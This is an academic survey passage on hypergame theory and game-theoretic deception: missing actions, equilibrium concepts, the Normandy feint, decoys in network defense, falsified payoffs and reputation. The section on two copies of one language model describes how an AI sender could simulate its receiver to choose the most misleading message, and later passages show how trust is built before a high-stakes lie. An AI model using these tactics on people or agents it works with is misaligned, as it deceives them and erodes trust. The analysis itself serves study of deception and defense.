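Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate a missing action with rock-paper-scissors. Two agents choose at the same time. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Agent 1 knows the full game, but agent 2 doesn't know that Scissors exists, for itself or for agent 1. Agent 2 therefore sees these payoffs for itself:

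| | Agent 1 plays Rock | Agent 1 plays Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays Rock | 0 | −1 |
| Agent 2 plays Paper | 1 | 0 |

Paper is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 2 plays Paper. It expects a tie because it expects agent 1 to reason the same way.

What happens next depends on what agent 1 knows about agent 2. Wang, Hipel and Fraser sorted hypergames into levels by this kind of knowledge. At level zero, everyone perceives the same game. In a *first-level* hypergame, the agents perceive different games, but none of them realizes it. In a *second-level* hypergame, at least one agent realizes that the games differ. In a *third-level* hypergame, at least one agent realizes that another agent thinks they differ.

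| Level | Situation | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Agent 1's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 knows Scissors | each action a third of the time | Paper | 0 |
| Second | Agent 1 knows that agent 2 doesn't know Scissors | Scissors | Paper | 1 |
| Third | Agent 2 does know Scissors, and knows that agent 1 thinks it doesn't | Scissors | Rock | −1 |

In the first-level case, agent 2's ignorance does not lower its average payoff. Agent 1 plays the safe mix, a third of each action, which wins, ties and loses equally often against Paper. Agent 2 starts to lose on average only when agent 1 finds out what agent 2 is missing. An agent can also be wrong about having found such a weakness, as in the third-level case, and then it loses every time.

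Agent 1 doesn't deceive agent 2 in the second-level case, because it sends no message and only exploits an existing gap. But an agent could also create such a gap on purpose or pretend to have one.

With two agents, a first-level hypergame contains two games, a second-level one four, and a third-level one eight. The theory allows any number of levels, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three, partly because experiments suggest that people rarely reason more deeply than that.

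### What agent 2 can learn from losing

After agent 2 loses to Scissors, it knows that Scissors exists and beats Paper. It doesn't yet know how Scissors does against Rock, or whether it could play Scissors itself.

Suppose agent 2 works out that Rock beats Scissors but cannot play Scissors itself. Its best plan against a capable opponent is then to play Rock a third of the time and Paper two-thirds of the time. Agent 1's best reply is to play Paper two-thirds of the time and Scissors a third of the time, and agent 2 loses 1/3 per round on average. If agent 2 can play Scissors too, it can play each move a third of the time and lose nothing on average. So of its original loss of 1 per round, two-thirds came from not expecting Scissors and one-third from not being able to play it.

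Agent 2 might have noticed a problem even before it saw Scissors. In the first-level case, agent 1 plays Rock a third of the time, which looks like a mistake to agent 2 because in agent 2's perceptual game Paper is better for agent 1 too. In the full game, Rock is a sensible defense against Scissors. An opponent that seems to play badly may therefore know about an action that the observer doesn't, but agent 2 could just as easily conclude that agent 1 is careless.

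Some learning rules would make this kind of error. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) describes *swap learning*, which Gharesifard and Cortés developed for agents that misjudge each other's preferences. Each agent keeps a ranking of the outcomes it thinks its opponent prefers, and swaps outcomes in that ranking when the opponent's choice doesn't fit it. This reduces misperceptions, but the revised ranking can contradict itself. Gharesifard and Cortés also offer a version that keeps the ranking consistent if the opponent has perfect information and plays its best strategy. Neither version seems suited to agent 2's problem, because if agent 2 saw Rock and changed its view of what agent 1 wants, it would be correcting the wrong part of the game.

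A misperception can also last indefinitely. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call a hypergame stable if the agents have no reason to revise their views after seeing the result. If agent 1 always played Paper, for example, every round would end in the tie that agent 2 expected.

### Which outcomes are equilibria?

In an ordinary game, a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. Researchers have extended this idea to hypergames in several ways, and the results differ a lot when one agent can't conceive of another's action.

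Trencsenyi and colleagues define a *hypergame Nash equilibrium* as a combination of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every perceptual game. The rock-paper-scissors example has none, because the only equilibrium of the full game is for both agents to play the safe mix, while in agent 2's game it is for both to play Paper. The definition therefore gives no prediction even in the second-level case, where it is obvious what an informed agent 1 should do.

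A strategic surprise can never be an equilibrium under this definition, because it doesn't exist in the surprised agent's game. The definition helps find outcomes where play could settle without anyone noticing a disagreement, but it excludes the cases that hypergames are best known for.

*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) uses almost the same name for a much looser concept. In its *hyper Nash equilibrium*, each agent plays its part in some equilibrium of its own perceptual game, and the two parts needn't come from the same equilibrium. The original definition covers only definite actions, but *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games* (Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima) extends it to random mixes. With mixes allowed, every finite hypergame has at least one such equilibrium. In the first-level rock-paper-scissors game, agent 1 plays the safe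 mix and agent 2 plays Paper, as expected.

Hyper Nash equilibrium allows surprises, but it also allows coordination failures that aren't caused by misperception. Suppose two drivers agree completely about the game and only need to choose the same side of the road. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. If one driver chooses left and the other right, they crash, but the outcome is still a hyper Nash equilibrium because each driver's choice belongs to some equilibrium.

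Kovach and colleagues describe a third convention, in which the analyst counts an outcome as stable for any agent that doesn't perceive it, because that agent can't plan to move away from it. This makes agent 1's win with Scissors stable for agent 2. That is reasonable before the round, but agent 2 will want to change its action as soon as it has lost, so I think it is misleading to call the outcome an "equilibrium".

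For a single encounter, it works better to solve the games in order, first finding what agent 2 would do in its own game and then agent 1's best reply. In the second-level case, agent 2 plays Paper and agent 1 replies with Scissors. Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, raises two problems with the usual version of this method. Analysts assume that the less informed agent will play an equilibrium of its own game, although rational agents needn't do so. Analysts also stop at some level of "what I think you think" without saying why.

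Sasaki proposes looking for actions that an agent could justify as a best reply to something the other might reasonably do. In his example, agent $i$ studies the game it thinks $j$ perceives. That game has a single equilibrium, in which both earn 1, and under the usual method $i$ would play its part in it. But $j$ could also justify two other actions, and against either of them $i$ would earn 3 by choosing differently. Sasaki therefore predicts only that $i$ will choose one of two actions. In fact, $j$ is unaware of the equilibrium, and $i$ would earn 0 by following the usual method.

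Sasaki shows that an analyst can stop following the endless levels at any viewpoint from which the game appears to be common knowledge. Agent 2 in rock-paper-scissors has such a viewpoint, because it believes that everyone sees the game it sees. There is also no question of whether agent 2 will play an equilibrium, because Paper is its best action whatever it expects its opponent to do.

*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) works backwards from an outcome that nobody expected, using logic programming to search for beliefs that would have made each agent's choice rational. This could help diagnose why AI agents failed to coordinate, but a single outcome is usually consistent with many different beliefs. For example, Agent 2 might play Paper because it doesn't know that Scissors is an option, because it expects Rock, or because it picked at random.

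### Betting on an opponent's ignorance

In practice, agent 1 won't be certain what agent 2 knows. Russell Vane's *hypergame normal form*, which he originally proposed for military planning, is a table for making decisions under this uncertainty. To build it, the planner writes down the full game as it understands it, lists the mindsets the opponent might have and how the opponent would play with each, and then gives each mindset a probability.

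Suppose agent 1 thinks that agent 2 doesn't know Scissors with probability $p$, and otherwise expects it to play at random. The upper part of the table then looks like this:

| Agent 2's mindset | Probability | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know Scissors | $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plays at random | $1-p$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted average | | $(1-p)/3$ | $(1+2p)/3$ | $(1-p)/3$ |

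If agent 1 plays Scissors, it wins against Paper and loses to Rock, so it expects to gain

$$\frac{1+2p}{3} - \frac{1-p}{3} = p.$$

The safe mix always earns 0 on average, so Scissors looks better for any $p$ above zero. But agent 2 might know more than agent 1 thinks, guess that Scissors is coming and play Rock. Vane allows for this with a number $g$, the "fear of being outguessed", which is the chance that agent 1 gets the worst possible result of its strategy. If $EU(s)$ is the expected gain from strategy $s$ and $W(s)$ is its worst result, the *hypergame expected utility* is

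$$HEU(s) = (1-g)\,EU(s) + g\,W(s).$$

Scissors has a worst result of −1, so its hypergame expected utility is $(1-g)p - g$. The safe mix scores 0 whatever the opponent does. Scissors is therefore better than the safe mix if

$$(1-g)\,p > g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g < \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, agent 1 should choose Scissors over the safe mix if it thinks the chance of being outguessed is below 1/3. With $p = 0.1$, the limit is 1/11. Even if agent 1 is sure that agent 2 has the ignorant mindset ($p = 1$), the limit is only 1/2.

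Agent 1 can also play a strategy between these extremes. If it plays Scissors two-thirds of the time and Paper one-third, it expects to gain $2p/3$, and its worst average result is only −1/3. With $p = 0.5$, this mix has the highest hypergame expected utility of any strategy when $g$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. Always playing Scissors is better below that range, and the safe mix is better above it.

Another compromise on Vane's list of candidates is to play the equilibrium of the smaller game. Here that means playing Paper, which earns nothing on average and can lose to Scissors, so it is never better than the safe mix. Kovach and colleagues show that this compromise does best for a short range of $g$ in their general comparison, but the example shows that a planner can't count on it.

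The probabilities aren't enough if agent 1 misjudges how an ignorant opponent will play. In their version of the table, Trencsenyi and colleagues assume that an opponent without Scissors plays Rock and Paper equally often. Against that opponent, Scissors only breaks even on average, so agent 1 should play Paper, which gains 1/2 per round. But an opponent that reasons well about the two moves it knows always plays Paper, and agent 1 should then play Scissors.

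Mathematically, $g$ works like the probability of an additional kind of opponent that knows agent 1's strategy and chooses the best reply to it. Agent 1 has to estimate $g$ without having met such an opponent, and the answer depends heavily on the estimate. If agent 2 really doesn't know Scissors, it has no reason to play Rock, so the only risk is that agent 1 is wrong about agent 2.

### Could a Bayesian game do the same work?

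A third kind of opponent can represent the fear of being outguessed, and types may be able to represent the rest of a hypergame too. John Harsanyi took this approach in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players*. An agent that is unsure about the payoffs or the available strategies assigns a probability to each possibility, and each possibility becomes a type. The signaling games in the earlier sections are Bayesian games of this kind.

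Sasaki and Kijima show how to turn any first-level hypergame into a Bayesian game:

- If an agent overlooks a player, add that player to its game with "not taking part" as the only sensible action.
- If it overlooks an action, add the action with a payoff of minus infinity for whoever takes it.
- All the agents now see the same players and actions and disagree only about payoffs, so turn each set of payoffs into a type.

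In the Bayesian version of the rock-paper-scissors example, agent 2's game includes Scissors, but agent 2 thinks playing it would be ruinous, so it still plays Paper and expects agent 1 never to play Scissors. Sasaki and Kijima prove that the hyper Nash equilibria of the original hypergame match the choices that the agents' actual types make in the Bayesian version's equilibria. In *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (2016), they extend the comparison to agents with views about each other's views.

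In the earlier models, sender and receiver share a prior, so a rational receiver is right on average. The translated hypergame drops this assumption. Each agent is certain that the others share its view of the game, and these certainties can't all come from one common prior. Agent 2 can therefore be wrong every time. It expects a tie but always loses to an informed agent 1 in the first round.

Types still can't represent an agent that has never thought of an action. Suppose one version of agent 2 has considered Scissors and rejected it as ruinous for whoever plays it, while another has never thought of it. Both play Paper, and the translation treats both as the first version. But they react differently when agent 1 plays Scissors. The first sees a known action and has to explain why anyone would take it. The second has a new idea, which Sasaki and Kijima describe as "I didn't think of that!",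 and may immediately see that the action is a good one.

An agent can't get the new idea from Bayes' rule. It can update the probability of an action it thinks unlikely, but it has no probability for one it can't conceive of. Assigning a probability of zero doesn't solve this, because the rule doesn't apply to events with probability zero, such as receiving a message that the sender never sends. It's also hard to find out which version of agent 2 one is dealing with, because asking it how likely Scissors is would tell it that Scissors exists. A researcher who asks a language model whether it has considered some tactic has the same problem.

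A hypergame doesn't distinguish between an action an agent dismissed and one it never thought of, because both are missing from the agent's perceptual game. So a hypergame can describe Gamelin's deployment without settling whether he overlooked the Ardennes or underestimated the risk there. Economists have developed separate models of *unawareness* to deal with the difference, such as those in Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* and Li's *Information Structures with Unawareness*.

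Bennett objected more broadly to Harsanyi's approach, arguing that people in real conflicts don't assign probabilities to their opponents' possible preferences, so a model that assumes they do misdescribes them. This objection seems less persuasive for software, since a programmer can build an agent that does assign these probabilities. But even that agent can only assign them to possibilities that it or its programmer has thought of. Even when the translation works, Sasaki and Kijima recommend using the hypergame if it captures the situation, because it is much simpler.

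### How far has the research got?

Hypergame theory is still a small field. Trencsenyi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "hypergame theory" and found 380 results as of April 2026. They removed duplicates, surveys, papers in other languages and 202 papers that only mentioned hypergames or used the term loosely. Of the 123 papers that remained, 74 used hypergames only to analyze a conflict from outside. In the other 49, the hypergame affects what an agent does or believes. About a quarter of those 49 came from one group of collaborators.

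The survey classes 35 of its 49 papers as having a complete hypergame model, but only three of the 49 spell out how the agent itself is built. Twenty-two are theoretical and contain no running system or simulation. Another 12 report controlled experiments. The remaining 15 describe systems that their developers tested in realistic simulations or similar settings, and nine of those use simplified versions of the theory.

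Hypergames are applied most in computer security, the only area where researchers have used Vane's normal form. Part of the difficulty in other areas may be that someone has to fill in the form's table. Trencsenyi and colleagues found no general method for an agent to fill it in as its situation changes, and no general-purpose language in which agents can describe and reason about hypergames. Brumley's HYPANT program reads a written description of a hypergame and finds its equilibria, but it can't update beliefs during play.

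Few of the papers involve language models. One uses hypergames to study how models reason about each other in guessing games, and another uses hypergames to detect coalitions from what the players say. A language model may fit the theory better than older programs, because nobody gives it a complete list of the other side's possible actions. It has to form its perceptual game from the prompt, the conversation and its training, so two agents can easily end up with different games. For the same reason, a researcher can't look up a model's game directly, as one can when a program stores its options in a table.

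## How does an agent exploit another's mistaken or limited reasoning?

An agent can know every action and payoff in a game and still lose because it misjudges how its opponent thinks. In 1944 the Allies led Germany to expect an invasion at Calais and then landed in Normandy. Standard game theory has trouble explaining why this worked. Each side's gain was the other's loss, so fully rational German commanders would have ignored any hint that took the Allies little effort to give about where they meant to land. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) explains the feint by assuming that some commanders on both sides reason only a limited number of steps.

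### The Normandy feint

In Crawford's game, an attacker chooses whether to land at Calais or in Normandy, and a defender chooses which of the two to guard. The attacker gains nothing by landing at the guarded place. An unopposed landing is worth 1 in Normandy and $a$ at Calais, where $a$ is greater than 1 because Calais was easier to attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Before they choose, the attacker sends a message naming one of the two places, and sending it does not itself affect either side's payoff.

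When $a = 1.4$, the value Crawford uses, two fully rational players ignore the message. The attacker chooses Calais 5/12 of the time, the defender guards Normandy 5/12 of the time, and the attacker earns 7/12, or 0.583, on average.

Players with limited reasoning think in steps. The simplest receiver believes the message, so a sender lies when it expects to face this receiver. A receiver that expects the lie guards the place the message didn't name, a sender that expects this tells the truth, and so on. However many steps they take, these senders either lie or tell the truth, and these receivers either believe the message or assume the opposite. In the model, the limited senders all attack Calais, the more valuable target, so the liars announce Normandy and the truth-tellers announce Calais.

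Let $r_b$ be the share of believers among receivers and $r_i$ the share of inverters, and suppose believers are more common. Suppose also that rational receivers always guard Calais. A rational sender then has two sensible plans. If it announces Normandy and attacks Calais, it fools only the believers and earns $a r_b$. If it announces Calais and attacks Normandy, it beats everyone except the inverters, though for a smaller prize, and earns $1 - r_i$. The Allies' plan is better if

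$$a r_b + r_i < 1.$$

A rational receiver that hears "Calais" is facing either a truth-teller that will attack Calais or a rational sender that will attack Normandy. The receiver loses 1.4 if Calais is attacked while unguarded and 1 if Normandy is, so it guards Calais as long as there are fewer than 1.4 rational senders for each truth-teller.

The following population meets both conditions:

| Player | Share of its side | What it does | Average payoff |
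|---|---|---|---|
| Lying sender | 60% | Announces Normandy, attacks Calais | 0.63 |
| Truthful sender | 20% | Announces Calais, attacks Calais | 0.21 |
| Rational sender | 20% | Announces Calais, attacks Normandy | 0.85 |
| Believer | 45% | Guards the place named | −1.04 |
| Inverter | 15% | Guards the other place | −0.28 |
| Rational receiver | 40% | Always guards Calais | −0.20 |

Rational receivers understand the trick but still guard Calais, because guarding Normandy would expose them to the truth-tellers who say "Calais" and attack there. By Sobel's test, the rational sender bound for Normandy doesn't deceive them by saying "Calais", because saying "Normandy" would have misled them more. After "Calais" they think an attack on Normandy is 50% likely, but after "Normandy" they would have ruled it out, since only liars bound for Calais say that. The same message does deceive a believer,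 which would have learned the truth from "Normandy".

If 65% of receivers were believers and 15% were still inverters, the rational sender would do better with the opposite trick, announcing Normandy and attacking Calais.

Gullible receivers lose no more than rational ones when enough senders and receivers are rational, because the rational players then randomize in a way that offsets the other players' predictable choices. In the balanced mix, only 5/12 of attacks go to Calais. Limited senders always attack Calais, so at least 7/12 of senders must be rational. Believers and inverters can each make up at most 5/12 of receivers, because a larger share of either would leave Normandy guarded too often after one of the messages. Within these limits, every sender earns 0.583 on average and every receiver loses 0.583.

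### True on average

Crawford's limited players have false beliefs about each other. In *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), the target's knowledge is correct but coarse. For example, the target may know how often an opponent lies but not on which occasions.

Suppose a fifth of senders always tell the truth. The others send eight messages, four true and then four false, and the fifth message concerns the decision that matters most. A coarse receiver knows only that these other senders lie half the time, which is right. It assumes that they are equally likely to lie in every message. After four true messages it therefore puts the probability of an honest sender at

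$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^4} = 0.8,$$

and expects the fifth message to be true with probability 0.9. The actual probability is 0.2. A receiver that knew the pattern would learn nothing from the first four messages, because every sender tells the truth at that stage.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect their approach to the *fundamental attribution error*, people's tendency to explain behavior by character when circumstances explain it better. The receiver takes four true messages as a sign that the sender is honest, although the sender was only waiting for a chance to lie.

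More experience won't correct this error if the receiver keeps the same kind of records. A purchasing agent that tracks only a supplier's overall accuracy can know that figure exactly and still trust the supplier at the wrong moment. To avoid this, it would need separate records for large and small orders. Crawford's believers, by contrast, would learn from a simple tally that messages are often false.

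*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested people in a game of this kind. About 25% of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic had a higher expected payoff than the others observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not especially cautious at the key period. The results fit a model in which three-quarters of subjects reason coarsely.

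### Staying in character

A deceiver can also create the error it exploits. In Gharesifard and Cortés's *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, two players take turns changing the outcome of a game. The target, called the *mark*, infers the deceiver's preferences from its moves by swap learning, the method described in the previous section. The deceiver wants to stop the mark from making a particular move.

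The mark, the agent being deceived, makes a move if it improves the mark's position and the deceiver seems to have no reason to respond in a way that leaves the mark worse off. To prevent such a move, the deceiver has to look willing to retaliate. It steers play to a suitable outcome, then makes a move that only a player who likes retaliating would make. The mark revises its view of the deceiver's preferences and drops its plan. Similarly, a shop that hates price wars might match one small price cut at a loss to make its rival think it enjoys them.

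The approach is *stealthy* if the mark already considers every move before the decisive one rational for the deceiver. The mark's beliefs then stay fixed until the deceiver is in position, which makes the mark easier to predict. Gharesifard and Cortés prove exactly when a stealthy route exists and give an algorithm that finds it. In their example, with 50 outcomes, each side moves twice before the decisive move. The deceiver estimates a 0.52 probability of reaching the position for that move, based on its own rule for guessing the mark's choices. If the mark makes a different move than predicted, the deceiver calculates a new route.

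*Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to *games on graphs*, where players move from state to state and one of them tries to reach a goal. In an eight-state example, a control agent's real goal is state 5, but its adversary thinks the goal is state 2. At state 4, the adversary can move to state 3, which is next to the supposed goal, or to state 5. It chooses state 5 and loses because that is the real goal.

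Stealth limits what the agent can do. If play is at state 3, the agent would like to step back to state 4, where the adversary would make its mistake. But an agent that really wanted state 2 would go straight there, so stepping back would reveal that something was wrong.

### A decoy, step by step

*Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs*, by Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues (2024), applies this to network defense. An attacker who doesn't know that decoys exist moves through a network toward a valuable machine. The defender can place two kinds of decoy, *fake targets* that look valuable and *traps* that look like ordinary steps on the way. Either kind stops an attacker that enters it.

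Suppose the attacker always takes a move that shortens its guaranteed route to a target. In the paper's example, the real targets are states 0 and 1, and the attacker is at state 5, where it can move to state 2 or state 7.

1. With no decoys, state 2 is one step from a real target and state 7 is three steps away. The attacker goes to state 2 and then wins.
2. The defender now makes state 7 a fake target. The attacker thinks it can win at once by going there, so it does, and the defender stops it.
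3. If the defender makes state 7 a trap instead, the attacker sees the original distances. It goes to state 2 and wins.

Some of the protection requires no deception. At state 9 the defender can move to state 8, and from there even an attacker that knew about the decoy could not reach a real target, because the decoy blocks its path. No disguise at state 7 can protect the defender at state 2, because the attacker there is already next to a real target.

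Kulkarni and Cohen's group prove that fake targets protect at least as many states as traps in the same places if attackers always shorten their route. Fake targets lose this advantage against attackers that choose at random among all the moves that keep a win within reach, because they no longer lure those attackers in. The number of states that decoys of either kind are guaranteed to protect is never higher against these attackers than against direct ones, and is sometimes lower. An attacker can therefore become harder to mislead by taking less efficient routes.

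Only the attacker is misinformed in this model. *Foureye*, by Wan, Cho and colleagues, uses a hypergame to study defense against advanced persistent threats (skilled, long-running intrusions). In this hypergame, the attacker and defender can each interpret the game differently.

### Falsifying the payoffs

A deceiver might instead misrepresent what the outcomes are worth. *Deception in Game Theory* (Davis, 2016) models a mark that sees a false payoff table and plays a Nash equilibrium of the game that table describes. The deceiver predicts the mark's choice and plays its best reply under the true payoffs.

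One example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each serve two years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess. Now suppose the deceiver convinces the mark that staying silent while the other confesses means serving 1.999 years instead of three. The mark still expects the deceiver to confess, but now thinks silence will bring a slightly shorter sentence than confessing. It therefore stays silent and serves three years, while the deceiver goes free. If the mark doesn't believe the lie, both confess and the deceiver serves two years, as it would have without lying.

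In Davis's larger example, two pilots have fired missiles at each other, and each must decide how long to guide their missile before turning to evade. Each has seven choices, from 0 to 15 seconds, so the table has 49 outcomes and 98 payoffs. A pilot's payoff gives equal weight to the chances of hitting and surviving. In the true table's equilibrium, both pilots guide for 10 seconds. Davis used a search algorithm to look for false tables that offered the best trade-offs between the deceiver's gain, the total size of the changes, and the risk, and it found seven.

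The most profitable of the seven solutions makes the mark evade immediately. The deceiver then guides its missile for the full 15 seconds and gains 0.095. Davis defines risk as the probability that the mark receives a payoff it didn't expect, multiplied by the deceiver's loss if the mark then makes its best reply. By this definition, five of the solutions carry no risk. In four of them, the deceiver still guides for 10 seconds, as in the true equilibrium, so a mark that discovers the lie has nothing to exploit. The fifth is the most profitable solution. It counts as riskless only because the mark receives exactly the payoff it expected, and the deceiver could still lose 0.048 if the mark learned the truth in some other way.

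All seven solutions change at least 94 of the 98 payoffs, but 12 changes are enough for the most profitable deception. Davis suspects that the search method added noise, and about half of the changes are smaller than 0.02. In the 12-change version, the deceiver doesn't change the payoff that the mark will actually receive. It lowers the mark's six other payoffs for the case where the deceiver guides for 15 seconds, and raises the mark's payoff from evading immediately in the six remaining cases. Evading immediately then looks best to the mark whatever the deceiver does. The search also made unnecessary changes in the prisoner's dilemma, where it changed three payoffs although one was enough.

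### Misleading an agent that learns by experiment

Even an agent that trusts only the payoffs it has really received can draw the wrong lesson from them. Suppose two firms sell similar products at no cost, and firm 2's profit is

$$\pi_2 = p_2\left(1 - p_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_1\right),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices. Firm 1's profit has the same form. Firm 2 doesn't know the formula, so it tries slightly higher and lower prices and moves toward whichever earns more. If firm 1 plays normally, both prices settle at 0.667 and each firm earns 0.444.

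Now firm 1 moves its own price up and down in step with firm 2's experiments. When firm 2 tries a higher price, its rival's price rises too and sends it extra customers. Firm 2 credits its own price with the whole effect. It keeps raising its price until

$$1 - 2p_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2 = 0,$$

where the last term is the error that firm 1 has introduced. If firm 1 otherwise sets its most profitable price, $p_2$ settles at 0.909 and $p_1$ at 0.727. Firm 1 now earns 0.529 and firm 2 earns 0.413.

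Firm 1 has not sent any messages or falsified any figures. It only needs to know when firm 2 experiments and that firm 2 benefits when its rival's price is higher, not firm 2's profit formula. Firm 2 can protect itself by timing its experiments unpredictably and measuring the results before firm 1 can react.

### When the deceiver is wrong about its target

Most of these deceivers need to know a great deal about the target. In Gharesifard and Cortés's model, the deceiver knows the target's preferences perfectly. Davis's deceiver knows the true payoffs and can count on the target to accept false ones. Real agents will sometimes misjudge their targets, and the consequences vary a lot.

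In the Normandy example, the sender loses little by misjudging the receivers. If the shares of believers and inverters were the reverse of what the rational sender thought, and rational receivers still guarded Calais, its feint would earn 0.55, compared with the 0.583 it could have guaranteed by ignoring the receivers' habits and randomizing. In the air battle, the most profitable lie gains 0.095 if it works and loses 0.048 if the target counters it perfectly. If those are the only two outcomes, the lie is worth trying when its chance of success is above about one in three.

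Stealthy strategies aim never to arouse the target's suspicion, and the models mostly leave out what happens if they fail. Kulkarni and Cohen's group, for example, explicitly excludes the behavior of an attacker that has noticed the deception. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), by contrast, account for detection. Their deceiver has only an incomplete model of how its opponent reasons, and it expects that the opponent may detect the deception and adapt unpredictably. It therefore chooses the plan with the largest guaranteed gain from deception. They demonstrate the method on a robot motion problem inspired by soccer.

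Suspicion can help a deceiver. A seller loses sales when buyers hear a rumor of fraud, because it needs their trust, but a network defender can benefit from a rumor of decoys, because it wants attackers to stay away. If an attacker loses as much by hitting a decoy as it gains by hitting a real machine, it gives up once it thinks more than half the machines are decoys, and the rumor alone may be enough to convince it.

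### Two copies of one model

When both agents run on the same language model, the deceiver has an unusually good way to predict how its target will respond. It can give a copy of itself the prompt that the receiver probably has, try several messages, and send the one that works best. The receiver can likewise check what a copy of itself would say in each state and use that to interpret the message.

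A sender that simulates a receiver that simulates the sender would never finish, so both must stop reasoning at some point. The outcome depends heavily on where they stop. Suppose two copies of an agent play the Normandy game, both reason the same number of steps, and each assumes that the other reasons one step fewer. At zero steps, senders tell the truth and receivers believe them.

| Steps taken by both | Sender | Receiver | Result |
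|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lies | Believes | Attacker lands unopposed |
| 2 | Lies | Inverts | Defender stops the attack |
| 3 | Tells the truth | Inverts | Attacker lands unopposed |
| 4 | Tells the truth | Believes | Defender stops the attack |

Deeper reasoning does not by itself give an agent an advantage, even against a shallower opponent. A sender that expects the receiver to believe the opposite of its message tells the truth, and so loses to a receiver that simply believes it. Each upgrade that lets both copies of an agent think one step further reverses the winner.

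The cheap-talk experiments described earlier give only a hint about how many steps of reasoning language models take. In the experiments by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, senders usually added their bias once, which looks like one step, but they would have earned nothing extra by going further.

A copy can protect itself by leaving the final choice to a random draw that the other can't see. If the defender guards Normandy with probability 5/12, an attacker that simulates it a thousand times learns only that probability and can't exploit it. A language model asked to "choose at random" may still favor one answer, so the draw should come from an ordinary random number generator.

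Copies also tend to share blind spots. If a tactic never comes up in the model's reasoning, neither copy is likely to use it against the other, but an outsider could use it against both. An operator can remove this protection by mentioning the tactic in one copy's prompt.

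## How far do reputation and repeated play keep agents honest?

The Allies needed Germany to believe them only once, but a supplier usually wants to sell to the same customer again. The prospect of losing that business can keep the supplier honest even if lying carries no direct penalty.

Suppose a sender earns $V$ per round from a relationship as long as the receiver trusts it. A lie earns an extra $G$ in the round when the sender tells it. With probability $d$ the receiver finds out, stops listening for good, and leaves the sender with nothing. The *discount factor* $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. All the later rounds together are worth $\delta V + \delta^2 V + \dots = \delta V/(1-\delta)$, so the sender stays honest if

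$$G \le d\,\frac{\delta V}{1-\delta}.$$

With $G = 5$ and $V = 1$, $\delta$ must be at least 5/6 if the receiver catches every lie, and at least 25/26 if it catches one in five. If we read $\delta$ as the probability that there will be another round, the sender must expect at least five more rounds in the first case and 25 in the second.

Slow discovery weakens the threat. At $\delta = 0.9$, the sender in this example is honest if the receiver catches every lie at once. If the receiver takes six more rounds to discover each lie, the sender loses only 4.8 by lying, which is too little to deter it. This doesn't count the other lies it could tell in the meantime.

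The punishment does not have to last forever. At $\delta = 0.99$, the sender loses more from being ignored for six rounds than it gains from the lie. The receiver's threat to ignore the sender is also credible, because babbling is always an equilibrium.

### Repetition allows honesty but doesn't require it

For the same reason, two agents can babble at each other forever, and many other arrangements are possible. A supplier could report truthfully nine times out of ten on condition that the customer buys whatever it offers the tenth time, and threaten to stop reporting truthfully if the customer refuses. If both are patient enough and the nine true reports are valuable enough, neither gains by breaking the arrangement. *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides by Manea (2016), states the general result that a patient player facing a series of short-lived opponents can earn almost any payoff above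 a certain minimum in some equilibrium. Meeting the honesty condition therefore makes honesty possible, but whether the agents are honest depends on their expectations.

A receiver can sometimes keep a sender mostly honest by counting its messages, without checking whether any particular one is true. In *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012) study a receiver that never sees its own payoffs. In their example, the state is L or R with equal probability, and the sender always prefers the receiver to choose R. In a single round, the sender would always say "R" and the receiver would ignore it. In the repeated game, the receiver divides time into long blocks and accepts each message in at most half the rounds of a block. The sender then does best to save "R" for the rounds where it gains most from the receiver choosing R. In this example, those are the rounds when the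 state is R, so nearly all its messages are true.

A quota keeps the sender honest only if his priorities line up with the receiver's. A professor who can recommend half the class will pick the strong students if he cares more about their success. If he would rather place his weakest students, a quota gives him no reason to be honest.

### Telling the truth until it matters

In the honesty condition, every lie yields the same $G$. Real stakes vary, so a sender can build trust when they are low and exploit it when they are high. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how an agent becomes credible by providing accurate information, and when it benefits from using that credibility to deceive.

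Suppose an adviser recommends a supplier to a buyer twice, first with a stake of 1 and then with a stake of 10. Many suppliers are available and only one is good, so the buyer can't profit by doing the opposite of what it hears. The buyer gains the stake if it follows a true recommendation, loses it if it follows a false one, and gets nothing if it ignores the advice. An honest adviser always names the good supplier. A hostile adviser gains whatever the buyer loses and loses whatever the buyer gains.

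If the buyer thinks the adviser is honest with probability 0.6, a hostile adviser tells the truth the first time. It loses 1 by doing so, but then gains 10 by lying about the larger purchase. The buyer knows that both kinds of adviser tell the truth at first, so it learns nothing from the first recommendation, and its belief stays at 0.6. It also knows that a hostile adviser will lie the second time, but it follows the second recommendation because doing so gains it 2 on average.

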